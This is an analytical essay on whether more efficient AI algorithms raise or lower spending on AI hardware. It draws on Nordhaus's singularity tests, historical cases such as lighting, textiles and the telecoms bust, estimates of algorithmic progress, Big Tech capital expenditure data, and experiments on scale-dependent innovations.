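A decade after his work on the cost of computing, Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) whether the economy was becoming dependent on information technology in the way that some computer scientists expected. He defined a singularity as a time when economic growth exceeds 20 per cent a year because rapidly improving computers can replace every other input to production. His test, as in Barnett's argument, is whether information goods take a growing share of spending as they get cheaper. If their share shrinks instead, further improvements in computing will eventually matter little to the economy as a whole.

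For households, Nordhaus compared changes in prices and spending across 89 categories of consumption, using data going back to 1929. The categories with the fastest price declines tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift towards slowly improving goods and services reduced the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. In six categories, including internet services and telecommunications, prices fell and the combined share of spending rose in every period. But when Nordhaus tested these six separately, he didn't find consistently elastic demand, so the rise may owe more to new products and higher incomes than to lower prices.

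For businesses, he calculated how each type of equipment's share of the capital stock (everything businesses own and use in production) changed as the equipment's relative price fell. An elasticity above one means the share grew as the price fell.

| Type of capital | 1965–89 | 1989–2000 | 2000–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripherals | 1.33 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Communication equipment | 2.05 | 1.08 | 0.60 |
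| Software | 2.65 | 3.64 | 1.25 |

A 10 per cent fall in the relative price of computers goes with a rise of roughly 3 per cent in their share of capital at an elasticity of 1.33, and a fall of about 4 per cent at 0.60. For both kinds of hardware, the elasticity declined before 2000 and then dropped below one, which agrees with the spending figures. For software, it stayed above one throughout. Part of the benefit of cheap hardware therefore went to software, and companies could become more dependent on computing while spending a smaller share of their money on computers.

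The method attributes every change in a product's share to its price, so these numbers aren't strictly elasticities. If companies buy too much equipment during a bubble and too little afterwards, the estimate will be high and then low. The last period starts in 2000, at the top of such a bubble, so 0.60 probably exaggerates how much the underlying response had weakened.

Nordhaus applied six further tests to production, and four gave negative or ambiguous results. For example, productivity growth wasn't accelerating, and he found no sign that official statistics were hiding a large acceleration. The other two results were weakly positive. Owners of capital were receiving a growing share of national income, and information capital was a growing share of all capital. However, most of the growth in information capital came from software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers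 and other information-processing equipment had recently declined. By extending the trends, he estimated that a singularity was about a century away or more, and concluded that it was "not near".

Nordhaus's projected dates deserve less confidence than his description of the past. In the growth model he used to illustrate a singularity, the economy grows at fairly ordinary rates for about 70 years and then takes off. Simply extrapolating past trends would miss such a takeoff until it was well under way. Nordhaus called his own projection of capital's income share "primitive".

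Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of these tests every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation. In July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six of its twelve measures were neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four gave mild evidence, including the share of information-processing equipment in the total stock of business equipment, which had returned to the levels of the early 2000s. This share has recovered less sharply than annual spending on computers, as one would expect, because the stock includes many years of earlier purchases.

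The Stanford team found what it classes as strong evidence in the remaining two measures, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. But both were rising long before the current AI boom. The team compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had stopped in 2010, so a measure can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise as before. The rebound in information-processing equipment is more informative about AI because it reversed an earlier decline.

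### Lighting, cloth, steel and cars

Economists have found similar changes in demand for much simpler products. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, estimated how demand for artificial light in the United Kingdom responded to prices and incomes over about two centuries. They measured the light people used rather than the fuel they burned, so a more efficient lamp lowers the price of light in their data, just as cheaper gas does.

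The price elasticity of demand for light rose to about 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s and then fell rapidly in the twentieth century. At 1.7, halving the price of light raises its use by a factor of 3.2 and spending on it by about 60 per cent. At 0.5, the same price cut raises use by only about 40 per cent and lowers spending by nearly 30 per cent. The early rise matters for AI because it shows that a weak response to falling prices can become stronger. Poor households may not respond much to a price cut if they still can't afford the product, and lamps became more useful once towns had gas pipes and then electric cables.

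Rising incomes also contributed to the growth in lighting. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that a one per cent rise in income raised demand for light by as much as 3.5 per cent in the late nineteenth century. Britain was getting richer while light was getting cheaper, so without such estimates it would be easy to credit efficiency with growth that came from higher incomes. The same problem arises with AI, where algorithms have improved while investors have become more willing to fund the industry.

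James Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) explains why demand might respond strongly at first and weakly later. It examines employment, rather than spending on machines, in the American cotton textile, steel and car industries. In all three, the number of workers grew for decades as productivity rose, then shrank while productivity was still rising. During the nineteenth century, for example, machines took over about 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers increased.

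In Bessen's explanation, people have many uses for a product and value some much more than others. When cloth was expensive, most people owned very few clothes, and when the price fell they could buy a second or third set. By the middle of the twentieth century most Americans had full wardrobes, so they bought little extra cloth even after a large price cut.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people might buy a product and that each would buy at most one. At a price of $10, 10 people buy it and total spending is $100. At $5, 40 people buy it and spending rises to $200. At $2.50, 70 people buy it, but spending falls to $175. At $1.25, 90 people buy it and spending is only about $113. Each time the price halves, more people buy the product, but spending rises after the first cut and falls after the next two. Someone who saw only the first cut would have good evidence that efficiency raises spending,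 but would be wrong to expect later cuts to do the same.

Labour in Bessen's account corresponds to chips in AI, because better looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, just as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each answer. The comparison is less exact for the later decline in employment, because foreign competition also eliminated American textile and steel jobs.

### The telecoms boom and bust

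The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s is the case people most often compare with AI, because companies were building expensive infrastructure while engineers were rapidly making it more efficient. Optical fibres carry data as pulses of light, and wavelength-division multiplexing let engineers send many colours of light through one fibre at once, each carrying its own data. They could multiply a cable's capacity many times over by changing the equipment at its ends, without laying another cable.

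Telephone companies laid much more cable anyway. A 1996 law had opened the US market to new competitors, investors were eager to lend, and executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, showed in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year, but their finding did little to slow construction.

The two growth rates imply very different needs for fibre. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold. If new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much traffic by the end of that period, a company that started with no spare capacity would need 20 times as much fibre under the first forecast, but only 8 per cent of what it already had under the second. The second forecast was correct, so companies that relied on the first had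 reason to dig faster when they should have stopped.

Efficiency made the eventual surplus of capacity much larger, but it wasn't enough on its own to cause a crash. In this example, traffic that doubles every year would have filled the existing fibre again in less than four more years. Many companies had borrowed heavily to build their networks and couldn't wait that long, because they had to pay interest while competing to sell capacity that hardly anyone needed yet. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had also hidden its losses through accounting fraud, followed in July. By 2003, US telephone companies' capital spending was roughly half its 2000 level.

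Internet traffic kept growing throughout the crash, and companies later made good use of much of the surplus fibre, so the telecoms case is poor evidence that demand for communication had been saturated. It shows that investment can collapse even when customers want more every year, if companies have borrowed to build for several future years at once. Nordhaus's figures suggest that a more lasting change was also happening, because the elasticity for communication equipment had already fallen from 2.05 to 1.08 in the period that ended with the boom, before the crash.

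### How far these cases apply to AI

History gives little support to any fixed rule that efficiency raises or lowers spending. In lighting, computing and probably cloth, buyers responded strongly to lower prices in one period and weakly in another. The growth of AI spending alongside better algorithms is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it may appear. Barnett accepts this, noting that anyone who predicted in 2000 that computing would keep taking a growing share of GDP had decades of data to support them.

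The same cases help little in predicting *when* AI spending might turn. British demand for light stayed in its most responsive phase for most of a century. Computing's share of GDP had a false peak in the mid-1980s, a second peak in 2000 and a recovery in the 2020s, and an observer could not have predicted any of these turns from the cost of computation. They depended on whether people found new uses for computers. A single-purpose product such as a lamp can run out of new uses, whereas computers have twice seemed to run out before people found more.

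Barnett expects AI to be an exception to the usual pattern because it could replace human labour. He thinks AI that could automate only the jobs people can do remotely would probably more than double GDP. If so, we could infer little about the market for AI workers from a saturated market for chatbots. But he is extrapolating from a decade of rapid improvement to abilities that AI didn't have when he wrote. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt the historical analogies, but it isn't evidence that spending will keep rising.

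Nordhaus was sceptical that a singularity was near, but he agreed that replacing human intelligence would differ from earlier innovations. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, while cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. As long as a job needs one person, that person's time limits how much more the machines can achieve. One possible obstacle he discusses is that the economy keeps creating new tasks for people while machines learn the old ones, but this protects demand for human work only while people learn the new tasks faster than AI does.

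The calculating machine is one small precedent for a machine that replaced a whole category of mental work. In the nineteenth century, businesses paid well for "lightning calculators", clerks who could add up several columns of figures at once. Nordhaus cites a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs in which an adding machine made a clerk six times as fast. Manufacturers built about 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, so businesses bought more of them as the machines became a good substitute for skilled clerks.

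Computers eventually took over nearly all arithmetic, and all the sums those clerks ever did would now cost almost nothing. Spending on computing grew because people wanted computers for other things, most of which no clerk had ever done. This outcome is less encouraging for the idea that spending on AI would rise to match the wages it replaces.

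## The record of algorithms and AI hardware spending growing together

As Epoch AI suggests in its footnote, algorithms have improved quickly in recent years, and hardware investment has grown quickly too. The table compares estimates of these rates. The figures for algorithms come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and Anson Ho's 2026 guide for Epoch AI. The compute growth estimate is also from Epoch AI, and the last row is calculated from company totals that Fitzgerald compiles.

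| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, pre-training only | 2012–2023 | 3× (range 1.5–64×) | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Algorithmic efficiency, leading models | 2023–2025 | 6× (1–50×) | Ho and colleagues |
| Algorithmic efficiency, catching up with existing models | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | MIRI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, best guess from all the evidence | Recent years | 10× (2–50×) | Ho's guide for Epoch AI |
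| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5× (4–6×) | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of all AI chips in existence | Since 2022 | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2024–2026 | About 1.7× | Fitzgerald |

Estimates of annual algorithmic progress differ widely, and the gap between them grows as the gains compound. Over three years, a threefold annual gain becomes a factor of 27, while a sixtyfold annual gain becomes a factor of 216,000.

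### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they infer it from each model's training compute, capability and release date. Some fit a formula to many models at once. Others pick a level of capability and track the least compute any developer has needed to reach it.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a formula to models released between 2012 and 2023. Its threefold estimate is best treated as historical, because it covers only pre-training and ends before developers began to get large gains from training models to reason. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho, who co-wrote the paper, calls this assumption "clearly false" in his guide for Epoch AI. He cites an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate of growth could be as much as nine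 times slower than the paper's estimate. The estimate is too high if developers with little compute make up for it with better algorithms. It is too low if the developers with the best algorithms also train the largest models, because the formula then attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to compute.

Ho and colleagues try to get around this problem. They combine the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They then assume that

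C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the effect of compute on capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives k, because they share a training recipe and any difference in capability should come from compute alone. The average k is 0.168. With the effect of compute removed, the capability of leading models rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

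This result depends heavily on k, and only three model families had enough data to estimate it, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold annual gain in efficiency, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. A low k raises the estimate because more of the growth in capability is attributed to algorithms, and because a developer would need more compute to match each unit of that growth. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs from the others.

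They also tried other methods on much the same data. When they estimated k from all models with known training compute, the annual gain was only 2.7 to 3.5 times. This is probably too low, because later models have both more compute and better algorithms, so the method counts some of the algorithmic gain as a gain from compute. A regression on compute and release date gave a factor of 20. Tracking the model trained with the least compute at each level of capability gave a median of 10, with individual results from 2 to 400.

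Aaron Scher's estimate for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also follows the models that used the least training compute. It is narrower because it measures only how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. For each level of capability, Scher draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a gain of 16 times a year, and an average using weights he chose by judgement implies 60 times. He expected a gain of about 20 times in the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 200.

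These lines often rest on a handful of models, and comparing just two can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could read this as an efficiency gain of 5^12, or over 200 million times, per year.

Catching up can also appear to take less compute than it does. When a developer distils a small model from a large one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute and leave out what was used to train the large one. Ho's guide for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. Distillation probably doesn't explain all of the high estimates of algorithmic progress, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very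 rapid progress.

Ho's best guess of a tenfold annual gain includes post-training, which most of the estimates capture poorly. He writes that his guess might change "depending on the day and what I had for breakfast that morning". One reason for doubt is that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have fairly similar designs but came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho thinks much of the difference comes from better training data, along with a few improvements whose benefit grows with the compute used.

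Lower estimates have some independent support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates between three and four times a year. One is the 2024 paper's, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and one is based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The price-based estimate doesn't depend on figures for training compute, though prices reflect the efficiency of running models more than of training them. A gain of at least two or three times a year seems fairly safe. It's much less clear whether progress has sped up since 2023, because the higher estimates for recent years also use different methods.

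### How fast hardware has grown

The fivefold annual growth in training compute is well established only up to mid-2025. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either some developer has done a run of that size without revealing it, or growth has slowed. There is some reason to suspect a slowdown, since Ho notes in a guide for Epoch AI that capabilities improved in the year before early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

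In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of all AI chips had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. In October, it reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the period covered.

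Companies are also putting more of their chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3x a year. Very large sites make it easier to train very large models, so this growth suggests developers haven't given up on larger training runs, whatever the public data on recent runs show.

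In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's spending rose by 118 per cent, Google's by 114 per cent and Meta's by 80 per cent. Microsoft's rose by only about 30 per cent, partly because of the late deliveries that led it to lower its spending plans for the year.

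Other counts give different growth rates for the same quarter. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* adds Oracle and finds that the five companies' spending more than doubled, from $105.8 billion to $230.4 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from leases, because Fitzgerald includes equipment that companies acquire through finance leases, while PYMNTS Intelligence counts only money spent on property and equipment. A company that switches from leasing chips to buying them will show faster growth in the PYMNTS Intelligence count even if it gets the same number of chips.

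Companies expect to spend more again in 2027, though few have given figures. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as planning to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet, Google's parent company, as expecting a significant increase. He thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars together. Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A trillion dollars would be about 37 per cent more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, a slower rate of growth than in the previous two years.

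Some expect the growth in spending to end. Oracle expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出*, a Taiwanese news report. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS Intelligence cites, 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

### Dollars and computing power

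As with the largest training runs, most of the growth in leading AI supercomputers came from higher spending rather than better chips. Epoch AI found that their performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while their hardware cost doubled, so each dollar bought about 1.25 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Similarly, the electrical power of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew faster, about fourfold each year, because newer chips do more work per watt, according to Epoch AI.

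Chip counts can understate growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of each quarter's shipments doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

Dollar spending can also rise without buying more compute. IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that earlier in 2026, Meta attributed an increase in its spending forecast to higher component prices. Chips and memory had become more expensive, so some of the extra money bought no extra hardware. Heavy demand for AI may have pushed these prices up, in which case the rise in spending still reflects what buyers are willing to pay for compute.

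Capital expenditure also includes buildings. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between 7 and 40 years. A company may put up a building long before filling it with chips, so capital expenditure can rise well before the compute it pays for is available.

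### What the joint rise shows

Spending on AI hardware has grown even as algorithms have improved, so more efficient algorithms don't necessarily reduce it. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 243 in five years, and developers could have cut their training compute by that much if they had only wanted to match their existing models. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew by an estimated factor of five a year, or about 3,000 over five years. Total capital expenditure also rose, so smaller budgets elsewhere did not offset this growth.

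Companies also expect efficiency and spending to keep rising together. Fitzgerald reports that Meta told investors its Muse model was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make the model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Fitzgerald also reports that Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 spending range by $5 billion. Meta evidently doesn't think a tenfold gain would leave it with too much hardware. However, it may be buying the hardware for other reasons, such as recommending content, targeting advertisements or training later models.

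This record doesn't show that better algorithms caused spending to rise, because it doesn't show how much companies would have spent without them. The four companies' capital expenditure has grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year since 2024, and better algorithms could have either sped up or slowed down that growth. If spending would have grown by a factor of 1.3 a year without algorithmic progress, better algorithms sped it up. If it would have doubled each year, because developers needed much more hardware to get the models they wanted, better algorithms slowed it down.

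For algorithmic progress as a whole, the first possibility seems much more likely. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost about $24 billion on today's chips with the methods of five years ago. Far fewer investors would have paid for it, and there might have been no AI boom. But this compares the progress that happened with no progress. The footnote is about whether somewhat faster progress from now on would raise or lower investment. That answer could be different, because the first gain of a few hundredfold may have created a market that the next tenfold gain will make cheaper to serve.

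Growth rates would be more informative than levels, but they don't show a clear pattern. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, according to Epoch AI, about when developers turned to reasoning models. By then, growth in the computing power of chips sold had fallen from its 2023 peak. If faster progress quickly led companies to buy more hardware, one might have expected chip sales to speed up too.

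This is only weak evidence against such a link. Sales grew so fast in 2023 partly because they started from a low level. Epoch AI also found that manufacturers couldn't make as many AI chips as they wanted in 2025 because advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory were in short supply. A better score on the index can come from more compute as well as better algorithms, so faster growth in capability doesn't prove that algorithmic progress sped up.

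### Why the cause is hard to identify

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are residuals, meaning that researchers estimate how much of the growth in capability came from compute and credit algorithms with the rest. If they underestimate the growth in compute, they therefore overestimate algorithmic progress, and vice versa. Suppose that matching a new model with last year's methods would take 30 times the compute its developer used last year. If researchers think the developer used 5 times as much compute as last year, they credit algorithms with a factor of 6. If the developer actually used 10 times as much, the correct factor is only 3.

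Such errors distort any comparison between the two series. If researchers underestimate a model's compute, hardware growth looks slower than it was and efficiency growth looks faster. Overestimating compute does the reverse. Across many models, these errors create a negative relationship between the two even if none exists, and they would make a real positive relationship look weaker.

An error in k can create the opposite illusion. If the true k is 0.20 but researchers use 0.12, they credit algorithms with some of the capability growth that came from compute. When compute grows fivefold in a year, this misattributes about 0.13 units of capability, nearly a quarter of a typical year's progress. The misattribution is larger in years when compute grows faster, so algorithms will seem to improve most when developers buy the most hardware. Across the three Llama families, k ranges from 0.12 to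 0.20, so the error could easily be this large.

Scale-dependent improvements also make it harder to separate the effects of algorithms and compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if an old innovation becomes more useful as training runs grow, researchers may mistake the effect of extra compute for a series of new algorithms.

Comparing algorithmic progress with capital expenditure avoids some of these problems, because companies report their spending independently of anyone's estimates of training compute. But other factors could drive both. When investors become more optimistic about AI or revenue rises, developers can hire more researchers and buy more chips at the same time. Algorithms could then improve while spending grew for years, even if neither affected the other. Spending can also improve algorithms by paying for experiments, so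 the two could rise together because spending drives algorithmic progress rather than the reverse.

The record is also short, because AI has dominated the large technology companies' capital expenditure for only a few years. That leaves very few annual changes to study, and the correlation between the levels of the two series means little, because any two series that grow steadily will be almost perfectly correlated whatever the reason. Quarterly figures provide more data points, but they aren't independent, because companies commit to purchases far in advance. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald. These include energy and inventory, but they are more than four times the company's planned capital expenditure for all of 2026. Its spending in any one quarter therefore partly reflects what it believed about AI earlier.

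Finally, the most important models are often missing from the data. Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for training, and they publish even less about post-training. Ho and colleagues had to estimate k from Llama models because Meta had published enough about them. OpenAI or Anthropic might get more or less from extra compute than Meta did, and their plans affect demand for AI hardware more than Meta's do.

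### Data that could separate the explanations

Comparing companies could help, because they all face the same general optimism about AI. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025 and Anthropic's probably grew faster, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, according to Epoch AI. Researchers could test whether developers that improved their algorithms more than their rivals later expanded their compute more, after allowing for differences in revenue and funding. Epoch AI publishes much of the data they would need, including compute estimates for five leading developers and figures on companies' revenue, funding and staff.

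A good measure of each company's algorithms is still missing. A developer could produce one by training a series of small and medium-sized models with its current methods and another with its methods from a year earlier. It could then calculate its own k and rate of progress without relying on public benchmarks and guesses about compute. The leading developers may well have such results already. Even with them, a comparison of five companies would be fragile, especially since good methods spread quickly and rivals respond to each other's spending.

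Timing could help show whether better algorithms lead companies to buy hardware or hardware leads to better algorithms. In the first case, new orders should rise after companies learn of an improvement, whereas in the second, algorithmic efficiency should rise after new clusters start running. Orders and spending plans would be more useful than capital expenditure, which can lag by years. For example, the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. Researchers could compare revisions like this with the dates of algorithmic advances, after removing the part due to higher component prices. They would also have to account for companies that may order chips early because they expect a breakthrough.

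Supply disruptions offer a cleaner test of how hardware affects algorithms. When a supplier delivers a data centre late for reasons unrelated to AI research, the customer temporarily has less compute than it planned. If its algorithms then improve more slowly than those of similar companies, the lack of hardware is a likely reason. Microsoft's late deliveries in 2026 are one such case, though they were probably too small to produce a measurable effect. Testing how algorithms affect hardware spending would require an unexpected algorithmic advance and records of how companies changed their hardware orders after learning of it.

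## Experiments and laboratory data on whether better algorithms need more hardware

If better algorithms depend on more hardware, a fall in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, and each new algorithm would give developers another reason to buy chips. Company records can't yet show whether this dependence exists, but experiments on small models and figures on how laboratories spend their research budgets provide some evidence.

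### Which innovations gain from scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this figure one innovation at a time. They replaced individual components of a small modern transformer (3.6 million parameters) with older versions and measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same loss, or prediction error.

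Most components made little difference. The modern way of representing word order made training 1.44 times as efficient as the 2017 version did. The largest gain from any single component, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. The gains also overlapped, so the measured combined gain was only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the individual estimates, including one for the transformer design itself. Adding published estimates for innovations that the team didn't test, such as better training data, raises the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

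The team then trained models of different sizes to see whether any innovation helped larger models more. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the older design that transformers replaced. In both, the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's curve is steeper, so its lead grows with scale. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at the weaker of two performance levels and 29 times as efficient at the stronger one. Based on the fitted curves, this lead somewhat more than doubles with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. A transformer with four components reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so later refinements seem to help small and large models about equally.

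The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that the old rule wastes more and more compute as training runs get very large.

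| Innovation | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Other innovations included in the estimate | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain. But the factor of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be a factor of 485 or 35,860, although the scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than tuning LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better at large scale. The estimate stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the gains from training models to reason.

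In these results, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the scale at which it is measured. For a model trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms might have improved only about twentyfold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the long-running trend of chip improvement.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the algorithm chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer buys more hardware every year to increase its training compute but keeps using the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only part of the network for each token. Its models become 63 per cent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate of progress by that second comparison is zero.

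*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* provides better evidence of progress at small scale. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and a recent open project called nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, which leaves an efficiency gain of about a hundredfold in seven years, or nearly twofold a year. The post's rough guess is that better data contributed a factor of eight. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data, so their experiments may understate how much a developer with fixed compute can still gain. However, some of this progress also depended on a large model, which the makers of nanochat's training data used to help pick out educational web pages.

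### Two formulas for capability

An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses two formulas to show why scale-dependence matters. Both give a model's capability C from the quality of its algorithms A and its training compute T. The usual formula is

C = A × T

The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Better algorithms help in the second formula only as long as the developer has enough compute to exploit them. It is a deliberately extreme case.

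In the following example, algorithms double in quality every year until year 4 and then stop improving. Compute stays flat after year 2 until it quadruples in year 5.

| Year | Compute T | Algorithms A | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 6,400 | 1,600 |
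| 5 | 160 | 160 | 25,600 | 25,600 |

The formulas agree until year 2, so we can't tell which is right from a record in which algorithms and compute grow together. In years 3 and 4, capability keeps doubling under the first formula and stays flat under the second. When the developer quadruples its compute in year 5, capability rises 16-fold under the second formula, because the developer can then use the better algorithms discovered in years 3 and 4.

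The second formula also changes how much developers want to spend. In the earlier model, a developer whose earnings rise with the logarithm of effective compute spends the same amount, say $1 billion, however good its algorithms are. With min(A, T) × T, it still spends $1 billion while poor algorithms are the limiting factor. As its algorithms improve, it buys more compute to match, until it spends $2 billion. Further improvements don't change its spending, because it already has better algorithms than it has the compute to use. Scale-dependent algorithms can therefore raise hardware spending up to a point, even where ordinary efficiency gains would leave it unchanged.

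The same appendix gives a rival explanation for the finding that past innovations favoured large scale. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods suited to scarce compute, and laboratories couldn't have tested methods that needed more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to getting more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change.

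On this view, a freeze would slow progress for a while but not end it. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't test this, because every innovation they studied comes from a period when compute was growing rapidly. The nanochat example mildly supports it, since people found large savings at a fixed level of performance once they looked for them.

### Whether discoveries need large experiments

The University of Chicago team that wrote for Epoch AI argued that innovations that help most at large scale are also expensive to discover, though such an innovation could still be cheap to discover. The team based its argument on a study by its XLab research group, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), which divides past innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale. From published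 results, the researchers estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts models, which they class as compute-dependent. Two typical compute-independent methods gave gains of about 1.7 times.

They also trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The table shows the training efficiency of each method relative to an unmodified model. A figure below one means the method made training less efficient.

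| Method | Class | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The compute-dependent methods did less badly in the larger model, as the team expected, but according to these figures neither improved on the unmodified version. The compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model, which is unexpected if they help equally at every scale. However, two models so close in size can't establish a trend. Multi-query attention is also a poor test case, because its main purpose is to make finished models run faster, and the experiment measured training.

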